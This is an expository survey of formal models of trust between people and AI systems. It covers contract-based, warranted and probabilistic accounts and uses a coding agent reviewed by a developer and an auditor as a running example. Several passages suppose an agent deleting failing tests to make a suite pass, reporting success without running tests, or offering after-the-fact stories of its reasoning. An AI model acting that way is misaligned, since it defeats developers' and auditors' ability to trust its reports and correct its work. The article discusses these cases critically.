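# Formal models of trust between people and AI systems

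## Who trusts whom, and with what

Trust is a relation in which one party depends on another for something that matters, knowing that the other may fail. Philosophers, organisational psychologists and computer scientists have all tried to define it, mostly as a relation between two people. A formal model goes further by specifying what must be true of each party for the relation to count as trust, so that people who disagree about a case can find out where they disagree. Such models are needed more urgently now that people rely on AI systems to score credit, analyse medical images and do a good deal of software development, often without any way to follow how a system produced a particular output.

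The *trustor* is the party that depends on the other, the *trustee*. Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, treats trust as a four-place relation R(A, B, φ, G) between a trustor A, a trustee B, an action φ, and a goal G that makes the action worthwhile. Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, add the context, because a model that classifies medical samples well when they resemble its training data may do badly on samples with rarer features, even though the task looks the same. They also make risk a precondition of trust, so the trustor must recognize that a bad outcome is possible. This exposure to harm is the trustor's *vulnerability*.

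A coding agent is a program, built on a language model, that reads a codebase, edits files, runs tests and proposes a patch, or change to the code. Whether someone trusts it depends on the task. They might trust it to tidy an internal script but not to rewrite a bank's login page. Wood (2026) makes the same point in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* with a lethal drone that an army at war might call trustworthy and a peacekeeping force might call untrustworthy, solely because their missions differ.

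### Willingness to be vulnerable

Much of the work on trust in technology starts from a definition written for workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of ...". The trustor expects the other party to perform some action that matters to the trustor, and is willing to be vulnerable whether or not it can monitor or control that party.

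Trust is a willingness to take a risk, and someone can have it without ever having occasion to act on it. It also requires more than being able to predict what the other person will do. A boss who always "shoots the messenger" is perfectly predictable, but that doesn't make anyone more willing to bring him bad news. Even predictably good behaviour is not enough for trust if its cause lies outside the trustee. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she does not trust if a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming her, and she may no longer be willing to cooperate if the manager leaves.

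Mayer and colleagues name three grounds for judging a trustee trustworthy. *Ability* is the set of skills that gives a party influence within a specific domain, so a person may deserve trust with an analysis but not with an important customer. *Benevolence* is the extent to which the trustor believes the trustee wants to do the trustor good, apart from any profit motive. *Integrity* is the trustor's perception that the trustee adheres to principles the trustor finds acceptable. Each is a matter of degree, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust.

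Ability applies to software almost unchanged. An agent may be good at repairing failing tests and poor at moving a database, and a developer can try it on both. Integrity applies partly. Mayer and colleagues count a match between a party's words and actions as one sign of integrity, and a developer can check the log to see whether all tests passed when the agent says they did. That check doesn't establish whether the agent acts on any principle. Benevolence is the hardest to apply. It implies a specific attachment to the trustor, such as a mentor has to a protégé, and it is hard to say what would count as evidence that a coding agent with thousands of users had one.

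*A Formal Account of AI Trustworthiness* (Bisconti, Aquilino and colleagues, 2024) recounts how researchers first applied the three grounds to technology unchanged, met the objection that machines don't act voluntarily and aren't moral agents, and looked for substitutes. McKnight and colleagues settled on functionality, reliability and helpfulness. Lee and See had already divided trust in automation into performance, process and purpose. Roughly, both lists keep ability but replace motive with a fact about the system's use. According to survey work by Malle and Ullman, on which Wood draws, ordinary speakers also care more about a machine's performance (whether it is capable and reliable) than its morality (whether it is sincere and ethical). The distinction is a little less clear for a coding agent, because it also reports on its own work, and a false report is a different fault from a bad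 patch.

Mayer and colleagues limit their definition of trust to a trustee whom the trustor perceives to "act and react with volition", which makes it harder to apply to AI systems. But the condition concerns the trustor's perception, not whether the trustee actually has volition. Jacovi and Miller count as AI only automation to which the user attributes intent, which comes close to meeting this condition without settling whether the system really has intent.

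### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust, trustworthiness and reliance often occur together, so it helps to distinguish them. *Trust* is an attitude of the trustor. *Trustworthiness* is a property of the trustee, its capacity to do what the trustor trusts it to do, whatever anyone thinks of it. *Reliance* is conduct. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025) adopts the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's definition, in which to rely on something is to act on the supposition that it will do a certain thing. One can act on a supposition while doubting it.

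*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reviews several experiments, including one by Perry and colleagues that found trust without trustworthiness. Forty-seven people worked on security-related programming tasks, some with an AI assistant. Those who had the assistant wrote less secure code but expressed more confidence that it was secure.

In the reverse case, trustworthiness without trust, a reviewer rejects a sound patch because of where it came from. In another study from the same review, Huang and colleagues showed 37 students code changes labeled as the work of a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted the changes with the machine label less often. The effect was small and the supposed machine was an older kind of repair tool, but any good change rejected because of its label is an example of this case.

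*Generative AI is untrustworthy* (Pritchard, 2026) illustrates reliance without trust with the example of a slapdash tax adviser whose boss regularly audits his work. The client relies on him for a correct return, and has good reason to expect one, but does not trust him. A developer is in much the same position as the client if her employer requires her to use a coding agent and she reads every line and reruns every test. Philosophers widely accept that checking and trusting are in tension. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry, past some threshold, the more a trustor monitors and constrains the trustee, the less she trusts.

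A model of trust needs to represent distrust separately from a lack of trust. Jacovi and Miller define distrust as refusing to be vulnerable to an agent because one believes it may act against one's interest. Someone who has never looked at the agent has no such belief, and so neither trusts nor distrusts it.

### The developer, the agent and the auditor

Suppose a developer merges patches from a coding agent into her company's software, and an auditor decides whether the company may use the agent. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the first relation, developer–agent trust, from the second, organisation–system trust. The two relations call for different evidence.

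The developer knows the codebase, the task she set, the lines that changed and the test results, but not how the agent arrived at the patch or what it would have done with a slightly different request. For each patch, she decides whether to merge it, ask for more evidence, or reject it. If she merges a bad patch, she may have to spend a night fixing an outage, or someone may find a security hole a year later in code merged under her name. If she rejects a good one, she wastes the agent's work and has to write the patch herself.

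How much a developer has at stake depends on whether she reviews the agent's work, as well as on the code itself. Pranav V and colleagues consider a single patch that fixes a failing test. If the developer reads the patch before accepting it, what matters is that it is correct and fits the surrounding code, and she can catch it when it does not. If the agent commits the same patch without review, the severity of failure and the agent's consistency matter most, because a subtle error may go unnoticed until the software breaks in use, and the agent will make the next such decision unsupervised as well.

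Developers report treating AI-authored patches differently from human-authored ones. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matched questions about both kinds of change, and 64.9% said they initially trusted the AI-authored ones less. If some uncertainty remained, 43.9% would block an AI-authored change, compared with 19.4% for a human-authored one. For AI-authored changes, respondents gave less weight to passing tests as sufficient evidence and more to their own reasoning through the critical cases. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause for 29.3%, twice the share for human work, because someone must be able to explain a change to answer for it later.

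But these are answers to a questionnaire. When Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject actual code revisions labeled as human or AI work, the label made no statistically supported difference, while greater complexity led developers to accept more incorrect revisions. Rahman and colleagues cite this result. A model that infers trust from what people accept and one that infers it from what they say could give opposite results for the same team.

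The auditor sees less of any one patch than the reviewer does, but he has broader evidence, including test results over many tasks, the vendor's documents and perhaps a log of incidents elsewhere. He will never see most of the code that his approval lets in. He can approve the agent, refuse it, or approve it on conditions, such as requiring a person to read each patch. If he wrongly approves it, he exposes every project that uses the agent and will have to account for the decision. The company loses useful work if he wrongly refuses it, though that loss is harder to notice. His decision and the reviewer's also depend on each other. If he approves the agent because she reads its patches, and she reads them less closely because he approved it, each relies on a check that the other has weakened.

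### Trust in machines, or only reliance

Most philosophers take trust to be reliance "plus some extra factor", in Katherine Hawley's phrase, and they identify the factor by looking at how people react to failure. People feel disappointed when an alarm clock breaks, but betrayed when a friend breaks a promise. If it makes no sense to say that a coding agent betrayed a developer, then the developer relies on the agent but does not trust it.

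Ryan (2020) argues in *In AI We Trust* that AI has no goodwill towards anyone and cannot bear responsibility, so it fails every account of trust that requires either. That leaves only rational prediction, which Ryan classes as reliance. On this view, calling AI trustworthy does some harm because it diverts responsibility from the people who build and deploy the system.

Pritchard reaches a similar verdict from a weaker premise, without settling what trust adds to reliance. The premise is that an informant deserves trust only if they present what they believe to be true. In an example Pritchard takes from Jennifer Lackey, a creationist schoolteacher teaches evolution accurately because the job requires it, but believes none of it. Her pupils can rely on her lessons and would still feel betrayed if they found out. Pritchard holds that generative AI cannot even be a candidate for trust, because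 it mimics human reasoning without understanding the language it produces, and believing a sentence requires understanding it. This is the neatest form of the sceptical case, but it depends almost entirely on the claim about understanding. Pritchard acknowledges that others dispute that claim and leaves open, with some doubt, whether agentic systems will be different. For a coding agent, which is such a system, Ryan's point about responsibility looks stronger, since it would apply even if the agent understood every line, so long as nobody could hold it to account.

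The best reply drops motives. On Hawley's own account, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and that they will do it, for whatever reason. Simion and Kelp extend the idea to artefacts, which have functions that come from their design or their history. These functions create norms, and being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's norms. On this view, an agent that breaks working code has failed at its function as well as surprised its user. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) discusses this view and includes the natural objection that a tool can hardly have the "commitments" or "obligations" that trustworthiness requires.

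Chen bases a different argument on people's growing vulnerability to AI systems and the aims those systems derive from their designers and users, but concedes that vulnerability alone proves little, since people are vulnerable to tornadoes and do not resent them.

The obligation may be real but fall on someone other than the AI. Jacovi and Miller observe that speaking of a contract implies an obligation on the AI's developer. Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, place trustworthiness in a network of people and artefacts instead of the artefact alone. A developer who uses an agent would then rely on the agent and trust its vendor. Ferrario avoids the dispute by making reliance the basic relation and trust a measurable property of it. Roughly, someone who relies on a system appropriately and does little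 to monitor it has a high level of trust. By that measure alone, a tired developer who skips her reviews might seem very trusting, so Ferrario also requires that the system's objective capabilities motivate the reliance.

A formal model can treat an AI agent as a trustee in the full sense or as something people only rely on. If the agent is a trustee, the model has to include what the agent owes, or it cannot be used to distinguish a breach of trust from an unexpected outcome. If people only rely on the agent, the model can leave out goodwill, but it then has to include the conditions under which the agent's behaviour would continue. For example, a client who knows that a tax adviser files good returns because of audits can predict that he will stop when the audits do. A success rate alone does not contain that information. Pritchard's parachute opens 99% of the time, but because of a design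 flaw it very nearly fails on every jump.

In some formal models, the trustor believes that the agent will keep a contract, meaning that it will behave in a stated way in a stated context. In others, she believes that it will succeed with at least a certain probability, or that it makes no false claims. The models also differ in what evidence may support the belief, from a record of past patches to a mathematical proof, and in whether they require the trust to be *warranted*, meaning that the agent's actual trustworthiness causes the trust. They differ, too, in how they treat a trustor who holds no such belief. She can refuse the agent or adopt *zero trust*, which means accepting nothing by default and checking each request or claim as it arrives.

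## Trust as belief that a contract will be kept

Jacovi and Miller, with Ana Marasović and Yoav Goldberg, hold that all trust in AI is trust that a system will keep some contract. The contract specifies what the system is trusted to do, which a developer leaves out when she says only that she trusts her coding agent. Their account extends Hawley's view of trust as belief in a commitment, which Tallant restated in terms of contracts.

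A contract in this sense can be any behaviour that the trustor finds useful, whether written down or simply expected, and it is seldom a legal document. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (Miller, 2022) gives the example of air traffic software that must calculate collisions correctly and within a time limit. People may expect a shop's recommendation system to be accurate and fair without expecting it to explain its recommendations.

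One system can be subject to many contracts. Robert Hoffman, whom Jacovi and Miller quote, is sure that his word processor will handle a simple document and equally sure that it will crash on a long one. He concludes that trust is not a single state. Jacovi and Miller reply that trust in any one contract can be a single state, and that Hoffman is describing two contracts. A developer might likewise trust her agent to fix a failing test without breaking others, but distrust its account of which tests it ran.

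### The definitions

Let H be a human, M an AI model and C a contract. Jacovi and Miller then define their terms as follows.

- M is *trustworthy to C* if M is capable of maintaining C.
- H *trusts* M to C if H perceives M as trustworthy to C and accepts vulnerability to M's actions.
- H *distrusts* M to C if H perceives M as not trustworthy to C and for that reason does not accept vulnerability to M's actions.
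- H's trust in M to C is *warranted* if M's trustworthiness to C causes it, and *unwarranted* if not. Distrust is warranted if M's lack of trustworthiness causes it.

The context is part of C, although Miller gives it its own symbol, n, so that H trusts M to C in n. Trust requires a perceived risk, so a developer who tries the agent on a script she is about to throw away neither trusts nor distrusts it. The same is true of a developer who thinks the agent cannot keep C but merges its patches because her employer insists, since she accepts the vulnerability without believing that the agent will keep C.

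Some writers instead use *trustworthiness* to mean the trustor's perception of the trustee, as Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues note in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences.

Under the contract definition, distrust carries no blame. If a developer keeps an agent away from database work because the agent is bad at it, the developer distrusts the agent to keep a contract for that work. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) reports Hawley's contrasting view that distrust involves a moral criticism that a mere lack of trust does not.

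Defining trustworthiness as the capacity to keep a contract leaves open whether the contract will be kept. Capacity is not enough between people, because a capable person may not intend to keep a promise, or may fall ill on the day. Jacovi and Miller argue that AI raises neither problem, since it has no real intent and its capabilities are well defined. That describes a simple classifier fairly, but it fits a coding agent less well, because an agent might be able to run a whole test suite and still, on some tasks, report success without running it. Miller's later wording, on which H believes that M *will* uphold C, is safer, because seeing an agent do something under test doesn't show an auditor that it will do the same in later use.

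### What makes trust warranted

A user's trust in a system is warranted if it is possible, at least in theory, to change that trust by changing the system's capacity to keep the contract. Suppose a system makes good predictions and has a handsome interface because its maker had a large budget and spent it on both. The interface is then a sign of good predictions but not a cause of them. If a user trusts the system because of its interface, someone could make the predictions worse without changing her trust, so her trust is unwarranted. If she trusts it because it has predicted well, making the predictions worse would lower her trust, so her trust is warranted.

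Some evidence suggests that interfaces have this effect. Jacovi and Miller cite a study by Ghassemi and colleagues in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy. But not every cue has this effect. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 Reddit users an assistant that displayed either one function or three, with or without a short rationale. People who saw three functions rated the assistant as more multifunctional, but neither the number of functions nor the rationale reliably affected any other outcome.

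Suppose two developers use a coding agent that attaches a summary to each patch. One trusts the agent because its summaries are clear and confident. Her colleague trusts it because its last sixty patches have worked in use. The vendor then switches to a cheaper model that writes equally good summaries but worse code. The first developer keeps merging patches because her reason for trusting the agent hasn't changed. Only her colleague's trust was warranted, since she sees more failures after the switch and starts to hold patches back.

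Now suppose that the vendor never makes the switch. The agent stays good, its patches work, and the developer who likes the summaries never regrets merging one. Her trust is still unwarranted, even though it is never betrayed. Jacovi and Miller accept this result, whereas on the usual account in sociology, trust was justified if the trustee did not betray it. Miller's two-by-two table of the possible cases, however, counts all trust in a trustworthy machine as warranted, even though the accompanying text says that warranted trust must not be a coincidence. The table therefore does not distinguish the lucky developer from her colleague.

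Warranted trust also differs from trust based on good evidence. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *well-grounded* trust, which matches what the system can do, from *justified* trust, which rests on good indicators. The lucky developer's trust is well grounded but not justified. If someone trusts an incapable system because she has read convincing but forged performance reports, her trust is justified but not well grounded. It also fails the causal test, because the forger would have written the same reports whatever the system could do.

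Ferrario and Loi (2022) point out in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* that a causal link between trustworthiness and trust does not justify any particular level of trust. For example, a developer might see the agent go from 60 good patches in a hundred to 70 and stop reading them altogether. Her trust responds to the agent's capacity, but she now trusts it far too much. Ferrario and Loi's ideal is therefore trust that is both warranted and justified, and that leads the trustor to monitor the system less. *Promise theory*, which models cooperation through the promises that agents make, also links trust to less monitoring. According to *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026), we trust promises because mistrusting them would mean doing the work of verifying them.

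The phrase "theoretically possible" is the loosest part of the definition. If someone replaced the agent with a program that produced random characters, even the developer who reads only the summaries would stop merging, so by that standard almost all trust is warranted. To tell the two developers apart, one has to specify how large a change in capacity should affect trust, how soon, and by what route. The threshold might be a fall from 95 good patches in a hundred to 85. The route matters because if the weaker model is also slower, a developer may lose trust because of the delay without noticing that the code is worse. The definition specifies none of these, so two auditors could apply it to the same person and reach different verdicts.

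### A classifier that is right half the time

The contract also affects what it means to trust that a system is correct. Jacovi and Miller imagine a classifier that chooses between two labels and is right 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss. Users might still have reason to trust it on some cases if its errors follow a pattern and an explanation of its behaviour shows where it tends to be right.

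Suppose a classifier scores loan applicants, half of them salaried and half self-employed, and classifies 90% of the salaried applicants correctly but only 10% of the self-employed ones. Its overall accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. A loan officer who knows this pattern can follow the classifier for salaried applicants and ignore it for the rest. Jacovi and Miller conclude that trust in a model's correctness depends on whether the user has access to the patterns that separate the correct cases from the incorrect ones, and is not really trust in the model's general performance. They also say that an explanation can make the system itself more trustworthy, because it creates a capability that the system lacked.

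Ferrario and Loi object that the classifier is exactly as inaccurate as before. The officer now uses it better, so the pair, not the classifier, has become more trustworthy. They call this pair the *AI-user dyad*. In their own example, a dermatologist and an AI disagree about an image of a skin lesion. An explanation tool shows that the AI based its answer on pixels far from the lesion, and the dermatologist overrules it. The AI is no better at reading images, but the two together make fewer mistakes. One could answer that a contract may itself require a system to reveal its pattern of errors. Ferrario and Loi think this begs the question, since explanations would then add to trustworthiness only because someone had written them into the contract.

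The dispute mostly disappears if the contract is narrower. The classifier could keep the contract "be right about most salaried applicants" even before the explanation, which gave the officer a reason to believe that it could. The same holds for an agent whose patches are good half the time overall but nearly always good on changes to web pages.

### Trust from reasoning and trust from behaviour

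Trust is warranted only if the trustor has some access to signs of trustworthiness. Jacovi and Miller distinguish *intrinsic* trust, which comes from the system's observable reasoning, from *extrinsic* trust, which comes from its behaviour.

Intrinsic trust in an AI requires that the user understand the system's true reasoning process, at least in the respects that matter to her, and that this process match her expectations of good reasoning. For example, she might expect a text classifier to ignore the number of commas. Similarly, a patient may trust a doctor who cites respectable studies, even if the patient could not follow them. A small decision tree is easy to follow, but a layperson who has no idea how to approach an expert task has no expectations to compare it with, and so gains no intrinsic trust.

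Suppose the developer reads that her agent traced a failure to a date conversion and corrected the conversion instead of loosening the test. She would expect the same of a good engineer. But the account supports intrinsic trust only if it describes how the agent actually arrived at the patch, and is not just a plausible story composed afterwards.

A patient may also trust a doctor who has a long record of correct diagnoses, or who graduated from a school known for strict examinations. For AI, extrinsic trust is essentially trust in the evaluation. Both the system and the evaluation must be trustworthy, and an evaluation is trustworthy if only systems capable of keeping the contract can pass it.

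Jacovi and Miller list three kinds of evaluation. An expert may vouch for the system, so that others trust it by proxy. Data from deployment show how the system handles real cases, but nobody controls which cases come up, and the right answers may not be available. Test sets include the right answers, and their makers can design them to test a particular contract, such as equal performance for people of different races. However, test sets do not represent the cases the system will handle later.

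Using data in this way rests on three assumptions.

- The data accurately represent what they come from. The labels are correct, and the cases were representative for the contract when someone collected them.
- Whatever produced the data has not changed enough since then to matter.
- The metric represents the contract, so that a system that does well can keep the contract and a system that does badly cannot.

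Any of these can fail for a coding agent. Some of the tests may be wrong, or the company may have moved to a new framework since the trial. A patch can also pass every test but be impossible for the next engineer to maintain, in which case the metric doesn't cover part of the contract. Jacovi and Miller illustrate this last problem with fairness, which has several formal measures. Each captures a different aspect of what society means by the word, and no system can satisfy them all.

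If a company uses a second AI agent to vouch for the first, both may fail on the same tasks. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents were instances of the same model, they failed together on 90.0% of the tasks on which either failed. If each agent fails on one task in ten, this much overlap means that both fail on more than nine tasks in a hundred, compared with one in a hundred if their failures were independent. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap significantly, but choosing that model from a different vendor brought no significant further reduction.

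### Measuring warranted trust

The causal definition suggests an experiment, and Jacovi and Miller set it out in three steps.

1. Measure how much the person trusts the system.
2. Change the system's real trustworthiness, for example by handicapping it, improving its predictions, or replacing it with an oracle that is always right.
3. Measure the person's trust again.

The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. Simply asking people whether they trust a system cannot reveal this.

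The experiment must also involve trust, so the participants must have something to lose. Jacovi and Miller looked at ERASER, a collection of seven datasets that researchers use to study explanations of language models. Only two or three of the datasets had tasks that would take a person considerable effort and also do some harm if the answer were wrong.

Miller adds that participants need a task with a measurable outcome, awareness of the risk, and a real choice about whether to rely on the machine. To compare explanation methods, Huber and colleagues had participants get to know two agents, one better than the other, and then choose which one would do each task without seeing its answer first. A company could run the same kind of trial with a normal and a deliberately weakened version of its coding agent, and have developers assign tasks before they see any patches.

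Studies of programming assistants often use a much cruder measure of trust, the rate at which developers accept generated code. Baltes and colleagues criticise work that does this, some of it by employees of companies that sell such tools. A developer may accept code because she is short of time, or because she has read it and found it correct. In the second case, her acceptance is little evidence of how far she would trust the agent with code she had not read.

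Even the three-step experiment's results need careful interpretation. If a participant's trust stays the same, she may have ignored the system's performance, or she may not yet have seen enough of its work to notice the change. Trust can also change too much. If a developer abandons an agent after a slight decline in its performance, her trust is sensitive to its trustworthiness but far out of proportion to the change.

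### How often may the agent fail?

Jacovi and Miller's definition calls an AI system trustworthy if it is capable of keeping a contract, but gives no error rate. It is therefore unclear whether an agent that breaks the build once in two hundred patches is capable of keeping the contract "do not break the build". If "capable" means that the system never fails, hardly any AI system is trustworthy with respect to any contract, but almost all are if it means only that the system can succeed. Recent work has tried to supply an error rate.

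Bhardwaj and colleagues use a contract with preconditions, which must hold at the start, and constraints, which apply at every step. Some constraints concern the state of the work, and others limit the agent's authority, such as which tools it may use or how much it may spend. Each constraint is *hard* or *soft*. Breaking a hard constraint once is a breach. The agent may break a soft one if it recovers soon enough, and the contract includes corrective actions to help it recover. For a coding agent, "never disable a test" might be hard and "keep each change small" soft.

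Let C_hard(t) be the share of hard constraints that the agent satisfies at step t, and C_soft(t) the share of soft ones. Over a session that runs to step T, the agent *(p, δ, k)-satisfies* the contract if, given the preconditions, both of these hold:

- P(C_hard(t) = 1 at every step t) ≥ p
- P(whenever C_soft(t) < 1 − δ, it is back to at least 1 − δ within k steps, before the session ends) ≥ p

Here p is the required probability, δ the tolerated deviation and k the number of steps allowed for recovery. With p = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, there must be at least a 99% chance that the agent breaks no hard constraint during the session. There must also be at least a 99% chance that, whenever it satisfies fewer than 90% of the soft constraints, it recovers within three steps.

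Because p applies to the whole session, it is more demanding than it looks. If each step carried an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of a hard violation, the probability of completing a hundred steps without one would be 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90, well short of 0.99. The guarantee also depends on its preconditions, so it lapses if the developer starts the agent on a repository that is already broken.

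An agent that meets the standard today may not meet it after an update. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) puts thresholds into the contracts, such as "maintain accuracy above 90%", and treats trustworthiness as a quantity that varies over time. In a simple example where only accuracy matters, a system's trustworthiness τ(t) is 1 while its accuracy is at least 0.9, 0.5 between 0.7 and 0.9, and 0 below that. Trustworthiness tends to decline as the world changes and to jump when designers retrain the system.

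Ferrario then uses τ to define when a system remains the same system. It does if its function, set of contracts and level of trustworthiness all stay the same. On this view, an agent that has become less trustworthy since the auditor approved it is no longer the agent he approved, so he has a principled reason to check again after an update. But a single number can hide differences between systems. Ferrario describes two parcel-sorting machines that count as identical because their overall levels are equal, even though they may differ in accuracy, reliability and safety, and admits that management finds this hard to accept. A company choosing between a coding agent that writes insecure code and one that writes slow code would have the same complaint. The account was useful for such choices because it kept the contracts separate, and a single number combines them.

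### What the contract leaves out

A programmer asks an agent to get the test suite passing, and it deletes the failing test, which satisfies her request but isn't what she wanted. Jacovi and Miller allow contracts to be implicit, but say that any discussion of trust must make the contract explicit, and that AI developers should state which contracts their systems maintain. This would prevent a user from assuming a contract that the developer never meant to keep, but it would not help with situations neither of them had thought of.

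*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that nobody can write a complete contract, which would have to match the agent's behaviour to its principal's aims in every possible state of the world. Every contract therefore leaves some situations uncovered. The law faces the same problem with human agents. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that the law fills these gaps with rules about what authority an instruction reasonably implies, and with penalties for misbehaviour. For example, an employee whose manager asked for a passing test suite could not reasonably claim permission to delete tests.

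*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) builds some of this flexibility into the contract, which describes a class of acceptable outcomes instead of one correct result. These outcomes include declining to answer and explaining why, and referring the matter to a person. So an agent that is unsure whether it may remove a test can stop and ask without breaking its contract. A separate procedure grades the whole sequence of actions, so a good final answer does not excuse a forbidden step. This is an improvement, though whoever writes the grading procedure will also fail to foresee some cases.

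An incomplete contract also gives the trustor a reason to stay alert even if she expects the agent to keep it. Jacovi and Miller treat distrust as trust in the negative scenario. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, cite psychological evidence that trust and distrust are related but separate dimensions, so a person can have a lot of both. They argue that trust makes people willing to rely on a system, but that to avoid overtrust, people must also be able to find reasons not to rely on it. Part of this fits the contract account, because a developer can trust an agent to keep one contract, such as fixing the bug, and distrust it to keep another, such as leaving the tests alone. The account fits less well when a developer expects a patch to be sound but still looks for flaws in it, because her suspicion is more a habit of attention than a second belief about the contract.

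### Does the auditor trust the agent?

Jacovi and Miller separate the person who checks a system from the person who trusts it. Trust requires being vulnerable to the system's decisions, but a domain expert can verify that a model reasons as it should without taking on that risk. Such an expert does not trust the model but has established that it is trustworthy, and other people may come to trust it as a result.

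Other accounts treat the auditor as a trustor. Pranav V and colleagues treat the relation between an organisation and a coding agent as trust in its own right, and an auditor who decides for the organisation acts as the trustor. Which view fits depends partly on the auditor's position. An outside specialist who is paid the same whatever happens has no stake in the agent's behaviour. The auditor in the running example will have to answer for an outage, so the agent can harm him. If he knows this, believes the agent can keep its contract and approves it, he trusts it even by Jacovi and Miller's definition.

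If the auditor is a trustor, his trust may be unwarranted. He may have approved the agent because its vendor is well known, for example, and might have approved a worse one too. If he is only a verifier, the concept of warranted trust doesn't apply to him, and we examine his methods instead. In either case, the company could test him by giving him a deliberately weakened agent, without telling him, and seeing whether he rejects it.

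The classification matters more to people who rely on the auditor's verdict. When a developer trusts an agent because the auditor approved it, her trust depends partly on her trust in him. Jacovi and Miller regard that as trust between people, to which their definition of warrant does not apply, and they say the same about trusting an AI because one trusts its developer. Yet they also count an expert's opinion as a source of warranted trust in the AI. The two positions are compatible if the expert's opinion depends on what he found in examining the system, and would have been different had the system been worse. The auditor's approval then warrants the developer's trust, but only in the version he examined. If the vendor updates the agent, her trust will stay the same whatever the update did, until someone examines the agent again.

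If the auditor allows the agent only on condition that a person reads every patch, he has approved the agent and the reader as a pair, which Ferrario and Loi call a dyad, and the two must keep the contract together. Evidence about the agent alone cannot show that they will. In Ferrario and Loi's account, the public can trust an AI in use partly because it can trust some of the users not to trust the AI completely. To find out whether his condition is working, the auditor would have to measure how many bad patches the agent writes and how many of those get past the reader.

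## Trust as belief, probability and a decision to rely

A contract specifies what a developer expects of her coding agent, but not how sure she must be before she merges a patch. One line of work breaks her belief into its logical parts. Another represents it as a probability, which she can revise with each patch and weigh against what she could gain or lose.

### The parts of the belief

In the late 1990s Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone analysed trust between agents, human or artificial, in terms of beliefs and goals. Andreas Herzig, in *A minimal logic of trust*, gives their analysis a precise form. Trustor i trusts trustee j to perform an action *act* in order to achieve φ if all of these hold, where Bᵢ means "i believes that":

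- Goal(i, φ): i has the goal that φ be true.
- Bᵢ Causes(j, act, φ): i believes that φ will result if j performs the action.
- Bᵢ Can(j, act): i believes that j is able to perform it.
- Bᵢ Will(j, act): i believes that j is willing to perform it.

Suppose the developer wants the dates on invoices to be right. She may wrongly believe that correcting the date conversion would fix them, that the agent can correct it, or that the agent will. Her trust would be misplaced in each case, but for a different reason.

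Herzig defines an action by the facts it changes and the facts it leaves alone. An agent *can* perform the action if it controls all of those facts. Causation is stricter than in everyday speech, because the action must bring about the goal φ no matter what anyone else attempts. If the goal includes keeping the login page working, and a colleague could break that page the same afternoon, the agent's patch does not cause the goal. A developer who knows this cannot trust the agent to achieve that goal, however good the agent is, until she narrows the goal to what the agent controls.

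Herzig defines the last condition, willingness, by what an agent attempts. This makes it much easier for an AI system to meet than a condition about intention would be. An agent is willing to perform an action if it attempts every change the action involves and doesn't attempt to change anything the action leaves alone. If an agent's task was to fix the code and leave the tests in place, and it deleted a failing test, then it was able to do the task but not willing. Jacovi and Miller's definition of trustworthiness, as the capacity to keep a contract, doesn't separate ability from willingness. Herzig's definition is limited because an attempt is a single event, so a developer who knows that the agent will attempt this task still doesn't know what it would do with a slightly different one.

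A theory of trust from 2023 gives intention more work to do. According to Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, a person holds several models of an agent at once. Each is a guess about what the agent can do, the situation it starts from and the goal it pursues, and each has a probability. Her trust that the agent will keep a contract C rises with

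P(C) = Σ P(C | M) × P(M),

where the sum runs over the models M. Imagine that the developer considers two models equally likely. In one, the agent aims to fix bugs, and its patches are good 99.8% of the time. In the other, it aims only to make the tests pass, and they are good 90% of the time. She then expects a good patch with probability 0.5 × 0.998 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.949. The goal she ascribes to the agent changes her forecast, and she need not decide whether the agent really has one.

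Zahedi and colleagues tested the theory on 123 people, who had to recommend whether a fictional company should buy a robot. Participants answered a trust questionnaire before and after watching a video of the robot at work. Their trust rose if the robot lifted a heavy block and fell if it couldn't. Trust also rose when the robot reached its goal by a needlessly roundabout route. When the robot helped a rival of the participant's friend win a contest, trust fell, but not by a statistically significant amount. Participants apparently cared more about whether the robot succeeded than about how it did so. The study had only about 20 people in each group and showed each person one short video, so it is weak evidence that people care little about a machine's purpose.

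On this account, a person's trust is appropriate if the probability she assigns to the contract being kept equals the actual probability. *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2021) similarly defines appropriate trust as a belief about trustworthiness that matches the trustee's actual trustworthiness. Baltes and colleagues call such trust well-grounded, but it need not be warranted.

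Herzig also distinguishes *distrust* from *mistrust*. To distrust an agent is to believe that it could achieve the goal but will not try. A developer who thinks her agent is willing but incompetent would distrust it in Jacovi and Miller's sense but not in Herzig's. Herzig describes mistrust as a kind of ignorance, in which the trustor lacks the three beliefs that trust requires. The formula is broader, since it covers anyone who does not hold all three, including someone who firmly rejects one of them.

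### When relying is a good bet

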